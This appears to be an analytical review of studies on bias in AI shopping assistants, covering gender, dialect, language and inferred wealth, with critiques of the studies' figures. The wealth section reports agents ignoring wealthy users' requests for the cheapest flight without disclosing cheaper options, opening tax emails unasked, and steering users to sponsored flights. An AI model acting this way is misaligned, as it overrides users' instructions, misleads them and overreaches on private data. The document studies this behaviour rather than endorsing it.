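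An instruction to avoid bias and stereotypes made the models sound less certain. It also weakened the most obvious gender stereotypes, but others replaced them. Llama's association between bras and women fell from 1.62 (about 5 times the odds) to 0.28 (1.3 times). With GPT-4o, baby walkers, wallpaper and cookie cutters replaced nail polish and dresses at the top of the women's list, and fitness benches and shaving brushes replaced gaming equipment and power tools at the top of the men's.

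Purchases of everyday goods probably reveal more about a shopper's gender than the film histories in *ITDR* did, because they may include bras, tampons or shaving brushes. Deleting the gender field could even hurt a man with an unusual purchase history if the model infers that he is a woman and recommends make-up, a mistake that stating his gender would prevent.

A model that can guess gender when asked will not necessarily use the guess when it recommends something. *Stereotype or Personalization*, by Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, found, however, that models made racially stereotypical recommendations both when users stated their identity and when they revealed it only through implicit cues. The researchers argue that chatbots should tell users when identity has influenced a recommendation, which would at least let users object.

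Of the tests described here, only the one with Amazon records can distinguish exaggeration from an accurate group average, because it compares the models with real purchases. It can't show whether some shoppers get worse recommendations, since the models made none. Researchers could use the same records to test this by holding back each person's latest purchases, requesting recommendations with and without the stated gender, and comparing how often the recommendations match those purchases for women and for men. They could also check whether people whose gender the model guesses wrongly get worse recommendations than everyone else.

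### Gifts for wives, husbands and children

People asking for gift ideas often mention the recipient's gender. *Gender Bias in Large Language Model Brand Recommendations* combines three experiments on such requests with Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok-4-1. The first, in December 2025, used 299 queries about gifts for a husband, wife or partner. The second, in January 2026, used 480 queries about gifts for a son, daughter or child. The third, in February 2026, used 500 queries about Valentine's Day gifts for spouses, boyfriends, girlfriends and partners.

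In Christmas requests, the models named 28% to 61% fewer brands for female recipients. In Valentine's Day requests, however, Gemini named 8.8% more brands for female recipients. The recipient's gender was also associated with the product category, with a Cramér's V between 0.23 and 0.38 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association).

Across the three experiments, 69 brands were "gender-locked", meaning they appeared for only one gender. According to Home of Direct Commerce's *Gender-specific words cause brands to vanish in AI recommendations*, Amazon's Kindle appeared in every list for a wife in the December experiment and in none for a husband. The neutral word "partner" still produced lists that shared more of their brands with the lists for wives (69%) than with those for husbands (38%).

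The December experiment came from Rankfor.AI, a company with a commercial interest in how brands fare in AI answers. The company attributes the results to "category gatekeeping", in which the models exclude whole categories before they recommend anything, but the lists can't establish that. The Kindle could be missing from the lists for husbands because other gifts were slightly more likely, just as the tool set never reached a woman in the two-gift shop. A small preference can produce a 100% to 0% split if a model gives nearly the same answer each time.

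The 299 queries in December also differed only in the recipient, so they are reliable evidence of how the models answered one question but weaker evidence of how they answer gift requests in general. Gan and Dong found that rewording a request changed film lists a great deal, and the reversal on Valentine's Day suggests that brand counts are also sensitive to wording or occasion.

If shoppers ask about wives and husbands equally often, a brand recommended only for wives can appear in at most half of the lists, which clearly limits the seller's exposure. The harm to shoppers is less clear, because a list with fewer brands may suggest gifts without naming a brand, such as a necklace or a weekend away, and is not necessarily worse. The experiments counted brands and categories but did not record which gifts the recipients would have liked. The three models also differed in the brands they recommended,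 with overlaps between models ranging from 0 to 0.68, so the choice of assistant may matter as much as the recipient's gender.

### Requests written in a feminine or masculine style

A shopper's writing style can also signal gender. The advertising research organisation ARF, the Marketing Science Institute and the company Iris Flex tested this with requests for birthday gifts that did not mention the recipient's gender (ARF, 2026).

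GPT-5 wrote most of the requests, at six levels from fully masculine to fully feminine. In the explicit version, ARF told the model how feminine the writer should sound. In the implicit version, ARF did not mention gender but specified how indirect, hesitant, polite, warm and emotionally expressive the request should be. ARF chose ten requests for each level and version, 120 in all, and added 20 written by ten men and ten women. GPT-5 then recommended five gifts, including brands, for each request.

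Requests that were more feminine led to more home and décor items, such as throw blankets and scented candles. Those that were more masculine led to more books, media and specialty gifts, such as e-readers and notebooks. Toys and games appeared mainly when the style was masculine but gender was unstated, and beauty products appeared mainly when the requests were explicitly feminine. ARF suggests that the model's safety training makes it less likely to recommend beauty products until gender is explicit, which would fit the pattern, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

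GPT-5 also used "cozy" and "luxury" more often in descriptions for feminine requests, and "durable" more often for masculine ones. Requests written by men produced more travel gear, games and electronics than those written by women, so the effect also appeared outside artificial prompts. But with only 50 gifts for each sex, a few unusual requests could account for much of that difference.

GPT-5 kept choosing the same products, so a change in category can determine which brands appear at all. Of the 28 blankets it recommended, 21 were the same Barefoot Dreams throw. A more feminine request therefore increased that company's chances of being recommended but did little for other blanket makers.

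ARF also recorded whether each recommendation included a price. GPT-5 left the price out more often as the implicit style became more feminine. Of these experiments with goods, this one comes closest to measuring worse service, because a missing price makes gifts harder to compare whatever the shopper's taste. ARF did not record the prices themselves, so the result does not show that women saw more expensive products.

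The price result is uncertain because the requests differed in content as well as style. In ARF's published examples, the most masculine implicit request asked only for item types and brand names, with no commentary, while the most feminine one asked for an approximate price range. If other requests varied in the same way, these differences in content could have created a gap in price information or hidden part of one. The gap did not appear in the explicit version or with the 20 requests people wrote themselves, although 20 requests are too few to rule it out.

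## Dialect and language of the request

Every typed request is in some language and dialect. Like the masculine and feminine styles in ARF's experiment, these can influence an assistant that has no other information about the shopper. The influence may be useful, as when a question in Norwegian brings up software that handles Norwegian taxes. But a model may also infer people's tastes from their grammar, or give some of them a worse answer to the same question.

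### Questions to Amazon's Rufus in six dialects

Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, tested whether Rufus, Amazon's assistant (since renamed), gave worse answers to questions in some English dialects. They took 30 questions from Amazon's announcements, such as "Is this jacket machine washable?" and "Where is my order?", and converted each into Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English. They used Multi-VALUE, a program that changes a sentence's grammar using a database in which linguists recorded 235 features of 51 English dialects. One feature of African American and Singaporean English is leaving out the verb "to be", which turns the first example into "This jacket machine washable?"

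Harvey and colleagues also kept the originals in standard American English. They wrote every version four ways: unchanged, in lower case, in lower case without punctuation, and in lower case without punctuation but with typos. This gave 720 prompts, which they entered by hand in Amazon's app from a new account, clearing the chat history each time. They counted an answer as unsure if Rufus asked for clarification or said it lacked the information, and as incorrect if it was factually wrong. For a question about a particular product, a correct answer had to refer to relevant text on the product page.

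Rufus gave unsure answers significantly more often to questions in Indian or Singaporean English than to questions in standard American English. It gave incorrect answers significantly more often for those two dialects and for African American English. Typos worsened the results, and Singaporean English with typos produced significantly more incorrect answers than standard English with typos.

Rufus answered incorrectly for 25 of the 36 product questions that omitted "to be" (69%), compared with 6 of the 108 that included it (6%). In those 25 cases, the missing verb led it to search for other products, perhaps because "jacket machine washable" resembles a string of search terms. The 36 prompts contain only nine different sentences, each in four formats, but the 25 errors must involve at least seven of those sentences.

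This is worse service, since the shopper asked about one jacket and no difference in taste could justify showing her others. The jacket's seller may also lose a sale to rivals in the search results. Harvey and colleagues suggest training Rufus to handle common grammatical patterns, which would not require knowing who the shopper is.

### Limits of the Rufus audit

The converted prompts only approximate how real shoppers write. Multi-VALUE changes grammar but largely leaves vocabulary alone, and it changes prompts more for some dialects than for others. The database lists 76 features used at least occasionally in Appalachian English but only 32 in Chicano English, so many Chicano English prompts were identical to the originals. The lack of a significant difference for Chicano English is therefore weak evidence that Rufus serves its speakers equally well. Harvey and colleagues also caution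 that the results concern text in these dialects and do not directly measure bias against Black Americans or Singaporeans.

Dialect written by real speakers might produce larger effects than synthetic dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that synthetic text understates the effects, and that all six models it tested preferred continuations in standard American English even after text in African American English. But automatic conversion can also exaggerate the effects by making a sentence harder to understand than anything a speaker would write. Harvey and colleagues discarded and regenerated some Appalachian prompts for this reason.

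The researchers entered each prompt only once, because repeating a question had consistently produced the same answer. Testing by hand was slow, so they also built a copy of Rufus to cover more prompts, using GPT-4o-mini and instructions that someone claimed to have extracted from Rufus. The copy also expressed uncertainty more often when prompts were in the minoritised dialects, and it matched Rufus more than 90% of the time on whether to express uncertainty. The researchers could not use it to check the incorrect answers because it had no access to product pages.

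A new account has no purchases that might help an assistant interpret an unclear question, so long-standing customers may have received better answers. Most of the 30 questions asked for facts or advice, so the audit provides little evidence about which products Rufus recommended to whom. The audit also did not cover speech. According to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026), the renamed assistant also works on Amazon's Echo devices, where pronunciation could cause further errors.

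### Restaurants recommended to Southern and Indian English speakers

Venkateswaran, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations*, tested whether dialect changes which items language models recommend. They used six open models, two sizes each from the Llama 3.1, Mistral and GPT-OSS families. They wrote ten restaurant questions and ten Walmart questions in each of three varieties: Southern American English, Indian English, and Hindi mixed with English.

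Each restaurant prompt listed the names of 100 Indian and 100 American restaurants from Yelp and asked for 20 of them, so a random choice would include about ten Indian ones. The researchers drew fresh lists 20 times for each question. They then fitted a mixed-effects regression for each model family:

Indian restaurants recommended = baseline + dialect + model size + combined effect of dialect and size + question + list + error

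The terms for question and list account for the fact that some wordings or lists lead to more Indian restaurants than others. Venkateswaran and colleagues then compared the dialects in pairs, using a stricter significance threshold to allow for the number of comparisons. The table shows the change in the number of Indian restaurants, out of 20, compared with Southern American English.

| Model | Indian English | Mixed Hindi-English |
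|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | +3.78 | +5.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.09 | +2.54 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | +3.08 | not significant |
| Mistral 7B | not significant | not significant |
| GPT-OSS 120B | not significant | not significant |
| GPT-OSS 20B | not significant | fewer (size not published) |

The effects for Llama 70B are large. Someone who asks for "20 good restaurants" in Indian English gets nearly four more Indian restaurants than someone who asks in Southern English, even though neither asked for Indian food. Some people would welcome these recommendations, while others would find their choice narrower because of how they write. The experiment has no data on diners' preferences, so it can't show how many people are in each group.

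The comparison may also overstate the effect of Indian English. It included no version in standard American English, so part of the gap could come from Southern English pushing the models towards American restaurants. Some of the Southern questions also differed in content. One asked for "down-home restaurants" and another for a "fill-you-up meal", both of which suggest American cooking. For Mistral, the published test of whether the effect of dialect depends on model size reports an F statistic of 1.73 and a p-value below 0.0001, but that F statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.18.

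Venkateswaran and colleagues suggest that GPT-OSS was less sensitive to dialect because it reasons better, but missing data could also explain this. They used only answers with exactly 20 names. A complete set would have had 1,200 answers per family. The degrees of freedom in the tests, which roughly track the number of usable answers, were 1,112 for Llama but only 303 for GPT-OSS.

These shifts give Indian restaurants more exposure and American restaurants less. The gain would probably be smaller in a restaurant app, because Indian restaurants made up half of each list in the experiment but only about 6% of the Yelp restaurants tagged as either Indian or American.

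### Walmart products

The product test prompts listed 100 names from each of seven Walmart categories and asked for 20 things to buy that day. The table shows which categories gained or lost places compared with prompts in Southern American English. Some results are averages over both sizes of a model, so they appear in two rows.

| Model | Indian English | Mixed Hindi-English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | no significant change | more sports, home, clothing and exercise; less beauty and personal care |
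| Llama 3.1 8B | no significant change | more sports and home; less beauty |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | less clothing and personal care | more health |
| Mistral 7B | more health; less clothing and personal care | more health and home |
| GPT-OSS 120B | more home; less clothing | no significant change |
| GPT-OSS 20B | more home and exercise; less clothing | more exercise |

Indian English alone did not significantly change the products that the Llama models recommended, but mixing in Hindi did. No category gained across all six models. A clothing seller, for example, would gain from requests that mix in Hindi with Llama 70B but lose from Indian English requests with Mistral. Venkateswaran and colleagues published only the direction of these changes, not their size, which could be anywhere from a fraction of a product per list to several products.

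This evidence does not show that the changes make the service worse, because the shoppers did not say what they needed and nobody recorded what people who write in each dialect buy. A better test would ask for a specific product in each dialect and check whether the recommendations met the same requirements.

### Separating language from location

A change of language can matter more than a change of dialect, but it usually coincides with a change of country. Dmitrij Żatuchin varied language and country separately in August 2026 for *The Language of the Question Selects the Market*. He used ChatGPT's public page without logging in, through internet connections in Berlin, Oslo, Istanbul and Tallinn. He asked in English and in the local official language for accounting software for freelancers, six times per combination. He also asked in Turkish from Berlin and in Russian from Tallinn, and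 ran a separate set of tests through OpenAI's API.

The table counts the runs, out of six, that included the most frequently named local supplier and the runs that included any global supplier.

| Location | Language | Leading local supplier | Any global supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | English | 3 (Lexware) | 6 |
| Berlin | German | 6 (Lexware) | 0 |
| Oslo | English | 1 (Fiken) | 6 |
| Oslo | Norwegian | 6 (Fiken) | 0 |
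| Istanbul | English | 0 | 6 |
| Istanbul | Turkish | 6 (Paraşüt) | 0 |
| Tallinn | English | 0 | 6 |
| Tallinn | Russian | 4 (Merit Aktiva) | 6 |
| Tallinn | Estonian | 6 (Merit Aktiva) | 1 |

For requests in the official language, a local supplier appeared in every run and a global one in only 1 of 24. For requests in English, global suppliers such as FreshBooks appeared in every run, and no local ones appeared in the Istanbul or Tallinn runs.

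Location determined which country's suppliers counted as local. When the question was asked in Turkish from Berlin, ChatGPT answered in Turkish but named the German suppliers Lexware and sevdesk in five of six runs each and the Turkish supplier Paraşüt only once. When the question was asked in Russian from Tallinn, the answers named Estonian suppliers and no Russian ones.

These are mostly examples of useful localisation, because accounting software has to handle national rules on value-added tax and electronic invoicing. A Turkish-speaking freelancer in Berlin needs a program that suits German rules. The English answers in Tallinn probably served users worse, since an English-speaking freelancer there faces the same rules as an Estonian-speaking one. Two of the six English answers noted that Estonian tax rules favoured a local system, but recommended five foreign products and no Estonian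 one. However, Żatuchin did not check whether the foreign products met the rules.

As a control, Żatuchin asked for project management software for a small marketing agency. The global products ClickUp and Asana dominated in every language, and no domestic supplier appeared, although Germany and Estonia both have some. He therefore suggests that the language of the request matters when national rules govern a product, and that having local suppliers is not enough. He tested only one product of each type, so this is a hypothesis.

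The counts also come from one wording of each question. A supplier that appears in all six runs might not appear every time, since one that ChatGPT names in 90% of runs would appear in all six about 53% of the time. Żatuchin runs Rankfor.AI, the company that conducted the December gift experiment and sells measurements of how visible brands are in AI answers.

### Local leaders and global brands

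Much of the evidence that models favour global or American brands comes from tests in English, including Rienecker and colleagues' tests of shoes and smartphones. The accounting results show the same preference in English but the opposite one in the local language, so the claim needs to specify both the language and the type of product.

A larger study, *The Language Blind Spot* (Żatuchin, 2026), found a similar pattern in 35,640 answers about 66 brands in 12 languages from GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. Asking in a brand's home language instead of English raised the share of answers that named the brand by 80 percentage points for local leaders and 15 for international brands. The questions asked for the leading companies in a named country, so stating the country in English was apparently not enough to bring up the local ones. Part of the gap could come from how names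 were counted, since an English answer might translate a name such as Lietuvos paštas, the Lithuanian post office, and the count could then miss it.

The local brands in that study were nationally or regionally important companies, so their gains do not show that small sellers benefit. *The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026) tested three AI search systems with Italian-language questions about sport, fashion and beauty, insurance, and travel. The most popular fifth of brands, measured by Google searches in Italy, still appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. A question in the local language may therefore replace a global leader with a national one without giving little-known makers more exposure.

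For some products, ChatGPT favors global companies over even the national market leader. In *ChatGPT searches in English, even when you don't*, Rudzki asked ChatGPT in Polish from Poland for the best auction sites. It favored eBay and other global sites, and either left out Allegro, the Polish market leader, or put it far down the list. When asked in Spanish about cosmetics, ChatGPT named no Spanish brands, and one of its background searches had added the word "global".

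Rudzki's employer, Peec AI, which sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers, reports that 43% of ChatGPT's background searches for non-English questions were in English in February 2026. Such searches could favour brands with more English coverage, but do not always. Turkish questions led to English searches most often, in 94% of cases, yet Żatuchin's Turkish question about accounting software, asked from Istanbul, brought up no global supplier.

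National regulation could explain why these results differ, because accounting software depends more on a country's own rules than auction sites and cosmetics do. If so, kettles are probably more like auction sites and cosmetics, and a small Estonian kettle maker could not rely on questions in Estonian to bring it more exposure.

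## Inferred wealth and the price of what is recommended

The tests of gender, dialect and language mostly recorded which goods a model recommended, not their prices. Price matters most when an assistant knows or can guess how much money a shopper has. In 2024, Kamruzzaman and colleagues found that models suggested luxury gifts for friends in rich countries and ordinary ones for friends in poor countries. An agent with access to a shopper's mailbox has far better evidence of wealth than a country name, because it may find payslips, tax forms or rent reminders.

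In 2026, researchers at Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University tested whether such evidence changes the price of what an agent recommends. They ran 13 models about 325,000 times on three tasks: finding a flight, a health insurance plan and a doctoral programme in computer science. The agents searched a catalogue with prices, much as a shopping assistant does, although none of these is an ordinary shop purchase.

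### Thirty-two versions of one shopper

The researchers invented 32 users, all called Alex, one for each combination of five attributes: finances (wealthy or living from one paycheck to the next), employment (executive or hourly worker), health (with or without a chronic illness), life events (stable or disrupted) and neighbourhood (high or low income). The 16 wealthy users and the 16 living from one paycheck to the next therefore had the same mix of the other four attributes.

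Each task had a fixed catalogue of 200 options. The flights went from Denver to Chicago and cost between $91 and $883. The insurance plans cost between $85 and $1,350 a month. The doctoral programmes ranged from paying the student $20,000 a year to costing $61,000.

Each request combined one of five neutral reasons, such as planning ahead for next year, with one of four aims. For flights, Alex asked for any flight, the cheapest one, the most comfortable one or one under $200. The agent could choose to look up Alex's attributes one at a time or, in other versions of the test, to open emails. It then gave five recommendations, and the researchers averaged their prices.

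### The gap by model

The main measure is the discrimination gap:

discrimination gap = average price for the 16 wealthy profiles − average price for the 16 low-income profiles

If the wealthy versions of Alex get flights averaging $400 and the low-income versions get flights averaging $250, the gap is $150. The formula only compares prices, so a positive gap could reflect good service, even though the measure's name suggests unfair treatment.

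To test whether the price gap could be due to chance, the researchers paired each wealthy Alex with the low-income Alex who was otherwise identical, which gave 16 price differences. If wealth had no effect, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive. They therefore recalculated the gap for all 65,536 possible combinations of plus and minus signs and counted how many of the results were at least as large as the actual gap.

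The table gives the gaps when agents could look up the profile. A dash means the model too often recommended options that were not in the catalogue or gave them impossible prices.

| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | Doctoral programmes, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $151 | $2,406 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $145 | – | – |
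| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $141 | $158 | $2,322 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | $141 | $133 | $3,827 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | $138 | $195 | $2,872 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | $112 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $1,061 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
| GPT-5-mini | $74 | $124 | $2,647 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | $14 | $17 | −$2,056 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |

The researchers report that eight of the 13 models systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. That matches the number of models with usable results for all three tasks, excluding the two smallest. The three Gemini models were therefore probably not among the eight because of missing data, since their flight gaps were as large as those of many other models.

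More capable models did not have smaller gaps. For flights, the gap grew with each step up in the Claude family and from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5, although GPT-5.5 had a slightly smaller gap than GPT-5.

The researchers say Qwen3.5-2B's gap was tiny because it looked up Alex's finances in only 30% of runs. GPT-5-nano did so in 87% of runs, so they conclude that it found the information but did not use it. Neither explanation fits the results of a further test, which put the whole profile into the prompt so that the models had nothing to look up. Qwen3.5-2B's flight gap was still only $12. GPT-5-nano's gap rose to $64 for flights and $128 a month for insurance, so that model evidently does use the information in some conditions.

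### Wealthy shoppers move up more than poorer ones move down

A gap of $150 could mean that the agent offers wealthy people more expensive flights, offers poorer people cheaper ones, or both. To separate these effects, the researchers compared both groups with runs in which the agent had no information about Alex.

Personal information raised the average price of flights recommended to wealthy users by $85 and lowered it for low-income users by $51. For insurance, it raised the average by $172 a month for wealthy users and lowered it by only $14 for low-income users. A few very expensive options could distort these averages, so the researchers repeated the comparison using each option's price rank. Wealthy users accounted for 70% of the total shift in rank for flights and 96% for insurance.

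The difference was greatest when Alex expressed no preference about price. Compared with runs without personal information, recommendations for wealthy users moved up by 35.9 percentile points in price, or about 72 places in a catalogue of 200. Those for low-income users moved down by 2.4 points, or about five places, a change that could be due to chance. These two shifts are less precise than the gap between wealthy and low-income users, because only about 200 runs per task omitted personal information.

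For doctoral programmes, personal information shifted recommendations towards cheaper options for both groups, but more so for low-income applicants. Low-income applicants got more programmes with full funding, while wealthy applicants got more with high rankings. The possible harm here is that poorer people never hear of the best programmes, whereas for flights it is that wealthy people overpay.

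*Where Should I Study?* (2025) found a similar pattern in university recommendations. A Mistral model recommended universities with a 41% lower reputation score to users described as low-class than to those described as high-class. The study calls this "digital gatekeeping", since scholarships might have made some of the universities it left out affordable. But an applicant with little money may prefer a funded place to a prestigious one with fees, and applicants were not asked what they wanted in either experiment.

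### Wealth in the inbox

In another version of the test, the agent had an inbox of ten emails, two for each attribute, instead of a profile. The subject lines were the same for every Alex, but the contents differed. An email headed "Your Annual Tax Filing" mentioned $847,000 in capital gains for the wealthy Alexes and $31,400 in wages for the low-income ones. The researchers also limited how many emails the agent could open. The table shows the resulting gaps for flights.

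| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile fields | $198 | $177 | $92 | $107 |
| Subject lines only | −$2 | −$1 | $0 | $1 |
| Two emails | $248 | $175 | $149 | $68 |
| Four emails | $122 | $129 | $76 | $53 |
| Eight emails | $67 | $83 | $53 | $17 |
| All ten emails | $59 | $91 | $41 | $23 |

With subject lines only, the gap was close to zero because the agent could not tell wealthy and low-income users apart. With all ten emails, the average gap across the 13 models was about 30% of the gap with profile fields. A shopper who never fills in an income field can therefore still get recommendations that depend on her income.

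This inference is much easier than guessing a shopper's gender from her purchases, because the tax email practically states the user's income. The agents also sought out financial information. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could open only two emails while searching for a flight, it chose the two about finances in 97% of runs. The researchers object to this even if the recommendation is good, because people do not expect an assistant to use a tax email for a flight search.

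Two emails had a larger effect than ten for most of the stronger models. The researchers suggest that the other emails dilute the information about wealth. The study's design probably adds to this dilution, because it varied the five attributes independently. Half of the wealthy versions of Alex also had emails about help to avoid eviction, and half had emails about shifts at an hourly job, so opening more emails often gave the agent contradictory evidence. In a real inbox, the evidence would mostly be consistent, so an agent that read more of it might steer more strongly.

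### Blocking one attribute at a time

The researchers also tested a simple privacy control that blocked the agent's access to one of the five profile fields. The table shows the gap for insurance, in dollars per month.

| Blocked field | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 122 | 191 | 284 | 217 |
| Finances | −14 | −1 | −9 | −3 |
| Employment | 171 | 210 | 317 | 246 |
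| Health | 126 | 220 | 323 | 219 |
| Life events | 124 | 201 | 287 | 232 |
| Neighbourhood | 131 | 210 | 317 | 236 |

Blocking the financial field almost closed the gap, while blocking any other field left it intact or widened it. The largest proportional increase that the researchers highlight is 40%, for GPT-5.5 when they blocked employment. They report the new gap as $151 in their text but $171 in their detailed results, and only $171 is 40% more than the original $122. The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026) wrongly attributes the 40% rise to GPT-5, whose gap rose by 10%.

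The increase from blocking employment is probably not due to chance, since the gap for flights grew for 12 of the 13 models and the average rose from about $118 to $141. One plausible reason is that an hourly job weakens the effect of wealth. When the agent can't find out that a wealthy Alex works by the hour, the financial field has more influence on its choice.

The blocking test does not support the researchers' broader conclusion that hiding attributes can fail because agents reconstruct a user's wealth from whatever remains. When they blocked employment, health, life events or neighbourhood, the agent could still look up Alex's finances directly and did not need to infer them. When they blocked finances, the remaining fields contained no information about Alex's finances, because executives and hourly workers were equally common among wealthy and low-income users. Even an agent that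 was good at inferring wealth would then have a gap of about zero.

The test shows that the financial field caused the gap, and it gives a useful estimate of chance variation. With finances blocked, the flight gaps of the 13 models ranged from −$11 to $17, so the main gaps of $13 for GPT-5-nano and $14 for Qwen3.5-2B could easily be noise. But the same control would work much less well in practice than in the test, because real executives are usually richer than hourly workers, and an agent that could see a shopper's job and address could still infer a good deal about her income.

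The researchers could check this with their existing profiles by blocking the financial field and comparing executives in rich neighbourhoods with hourly workers in poor ones. A large difference would mean that job and address can replace the missing field.

### When the shopper asks for the cheapest flight

A wealthy traveller who expresses no preference may be happy with a more expensive flight, but that doesn't justify recommending one when she asks for the cheapest. The researchers published flight prices by type of request for three models. When users asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for the cheapest flight, its recommendations averaged $336 for wealthy users and $128 for low-income users. This $208 difference was larger than the model's average gap over all requests.

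Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly failed to follow the instruction for wealthy users, since its results for low-income users show that much cheaper flights were available. (The researchers write at one point that users got a flight $208 more expensive than the cheapest option, but $208 is the difference between the two groups.)

The other two models mostly did as Alex asked. The gap fell to $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8. Because each figure averages five recommendations, a $20 gap could arise if both groups got the same four flights and the fifth flight recommended to wealthy users cost $100 more. The cheapest flight could still have topped both lists. A $20 gap is also only slightly larger than the $17 gap that appeared by chance when the researchers blocked the financial field.

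Some agents ignored a request for the cheapest option when they knew that the user was wealthy. They rarely admitted it, and in most cases they presented the more expensive itinerary without mentioning that a cheaper one existed. The researchers conclude that agents override users' preferences in most cases to serve wealthier users more expensive products. Their figures do not support such a strong claim, because only one of the three models kept a large gap.

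Because the gaps are small when users mention price, the main results understate the gaps when they don't. The $198 gap for Claude Opus 4.8 is an average across all four types of request. If the $20 gap comes from the same runs and the gap under a price limit was about zero, the gaps for the other two types must average about $386.

When users asked for the most comfortable flight, prices rose for everyone, but wealthy users still got more expensive flights than low-income users. In this case the model fails to follow low-income users' instructions, because a traveller who wants comfort and is willing to pay for it may not see the best seats.

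The experiment used only single requests, so it doesn't show how the agents would respond if a traveller said the flights were too expensive. The researchers also used the models through their APIs with a neutral instruction. According to The News International, OpenAI said the version tested differs from its consumer shopping product.

### Price limits and budgets

Setting a price limit reduced the gap more than asking for the "cheapest" option. When users asked for a flight under $200 or an insurance plan under $220 a month, the gap fell close to zero for most of the stronger models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers suspect that agents interpret "cheapest" relative to what the user seems able to afford comfortably, whereas a price limit leaves less room for interpretation.

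Part of this improvement follows from the limit itself. The cheapest flight in the catalogue cost $91, so the gap cannot exceed $109 if an agent obeys a $200 limit. The gaps were near zero, which is smaller than the limit guarantees, but $200 was also quite tight for a catalogue with prices up to $883, and a looser limit might have reduced the gap much less. If Ruth, the invented shopper from earlier, sets a limit of $150 for a kettle when good ones cost $40, an agent that infers she is well paid can still fill her list with $140 kettles.

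In *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, Chen, Weng and Moro (2026) gave five models lists of 100 real restaurants in the same neighbourhood and asked them to recommend ten. They created 320 user profiles by combining five income levels with different ages, sexes and places of residence, and estimated prices from records of what customers had spent at each restaurant. For users with a household income above $200,000, the models recommended restaurants where the average transaction was 117% higher than at those they recommended for users with an income below $25,000.

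Chen and colleagues then added the same budget to every prompt, high enough to rule out few venues. The richest users still got venues where the average transaction was $13.30 higher than for the poorest. The shared budget should have removed this difference if the models were only matching venues to what users could afford. Eight of the 13 differences between groups that were significant without a budget remained significant with one.

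Chen and colleagues interpret the remaining differences as bias based on expectations about who users are. People with the same dinner budget can still have different tastes, so some of the difference might be useful. But income still affects a model's recommendations when the budget is generous. Together, the two experiments suggest that a price limit mainly excludes expensive options and does little to change which of the remaining options the model recommends to a wealthy user.

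In the restaurant test, the venues recommended to the richest users had 37% fewer visits than those recommended to the poorest. A little-known expensive restaurant could therefore gain exposure when wealthy people ask, while a little-known cheap one would depend on requests from poorer people, whose recommendations favor popular places. Makers of expensive and cheap kettles could face a similar difference, but nobody has tested this with shop goods.

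### Whether a more expensive recommendation is worse

The flights that agents recommended to wealthy users tended to have fewer stops, better cabins and better-known airlines. Many wealthy travellers would choose such flights. The Cisco and Carnegie Mellon researchers did not study real users or measure satisfaction, and they acknowledge that the higher prices may not have made anyone worse off. They also divided users into only two groups, one very comfortable and one struggling, so the gaps they found are probably larger than those between typical shoppers.

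Recommending different insurance to wealthy users is harder to defend as good service. They got plans with lower deductibles (the amount a patient pays before the insurer does) and wider coverage, and with Claude Opus 4.8 the difference came to about $3,400 a year. A person with large savings can afford an unexpected medical bill more easily than a person with none, so wealth alone is a weak reason to recommend more protection. Some wealthy people would still want the broader choice of doctors, but only their own decisions could show how many.

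*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) removed much of this ambiguity by offering models two equivalent flights, one costing nearly twice as much as the other. The airline selling the more expensive flight was a sponsor, and the prompt encouraged but did not require the models to favour sponsors. Details in each user's request, such as a job, suggested whether the user was privileged or disadvantaged. On average, the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight to 64.1% of privileged users and 48.6% of disadvantaged ones. The difference was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and two for Claude 4.5 Opus.

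In this case, wealthy travellers got nothing for their extra money. The models may still have had something like a reason for treating the groups differently. In a further test, Wu and colleagues gave the user's exact wealth and described the user's benefit from a flight as:

benefit = value of the flight − price / user's wealth

By this formula, an extra $200 reduces the benefit by half a unit for a person with $400, but by only a thousandth of a unit for a person with $200,000. A model that balanced the benefits to the sponsor and the user would therefore recommend the sponsored flight more readily to wealthy people, because they lose less. Most of the models did respond to the user's benefit as measured by this formula. The pattern could therefore come from protecting poorer users rather than exploiting richer ones, although richer users still overpay.

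Instructing a model to act only in the customer's interest does not reliably make it recommend sponsored options less often. When Wu and colleagues gave models this instruction, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more often, in many cases more than 90% of the time.

The Cisco and Carnegie Mellon experiment found steering without sponsors, so steering does not require a commission. A useful next experiment would combine the two designs by adding pairs of equivalent flights at different prices to an ordinary catalogue without sponsors. If an agent still chose the more expensive flight of a pair more often for wealthy users, better quality could not explain it. To learn whether people welcome the better cabins and plans, researchers would need participants who spend their own money, or at least keep what they save, as in the clothing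 experiment by Zac and Gal.

### Steering and surveillance pricing

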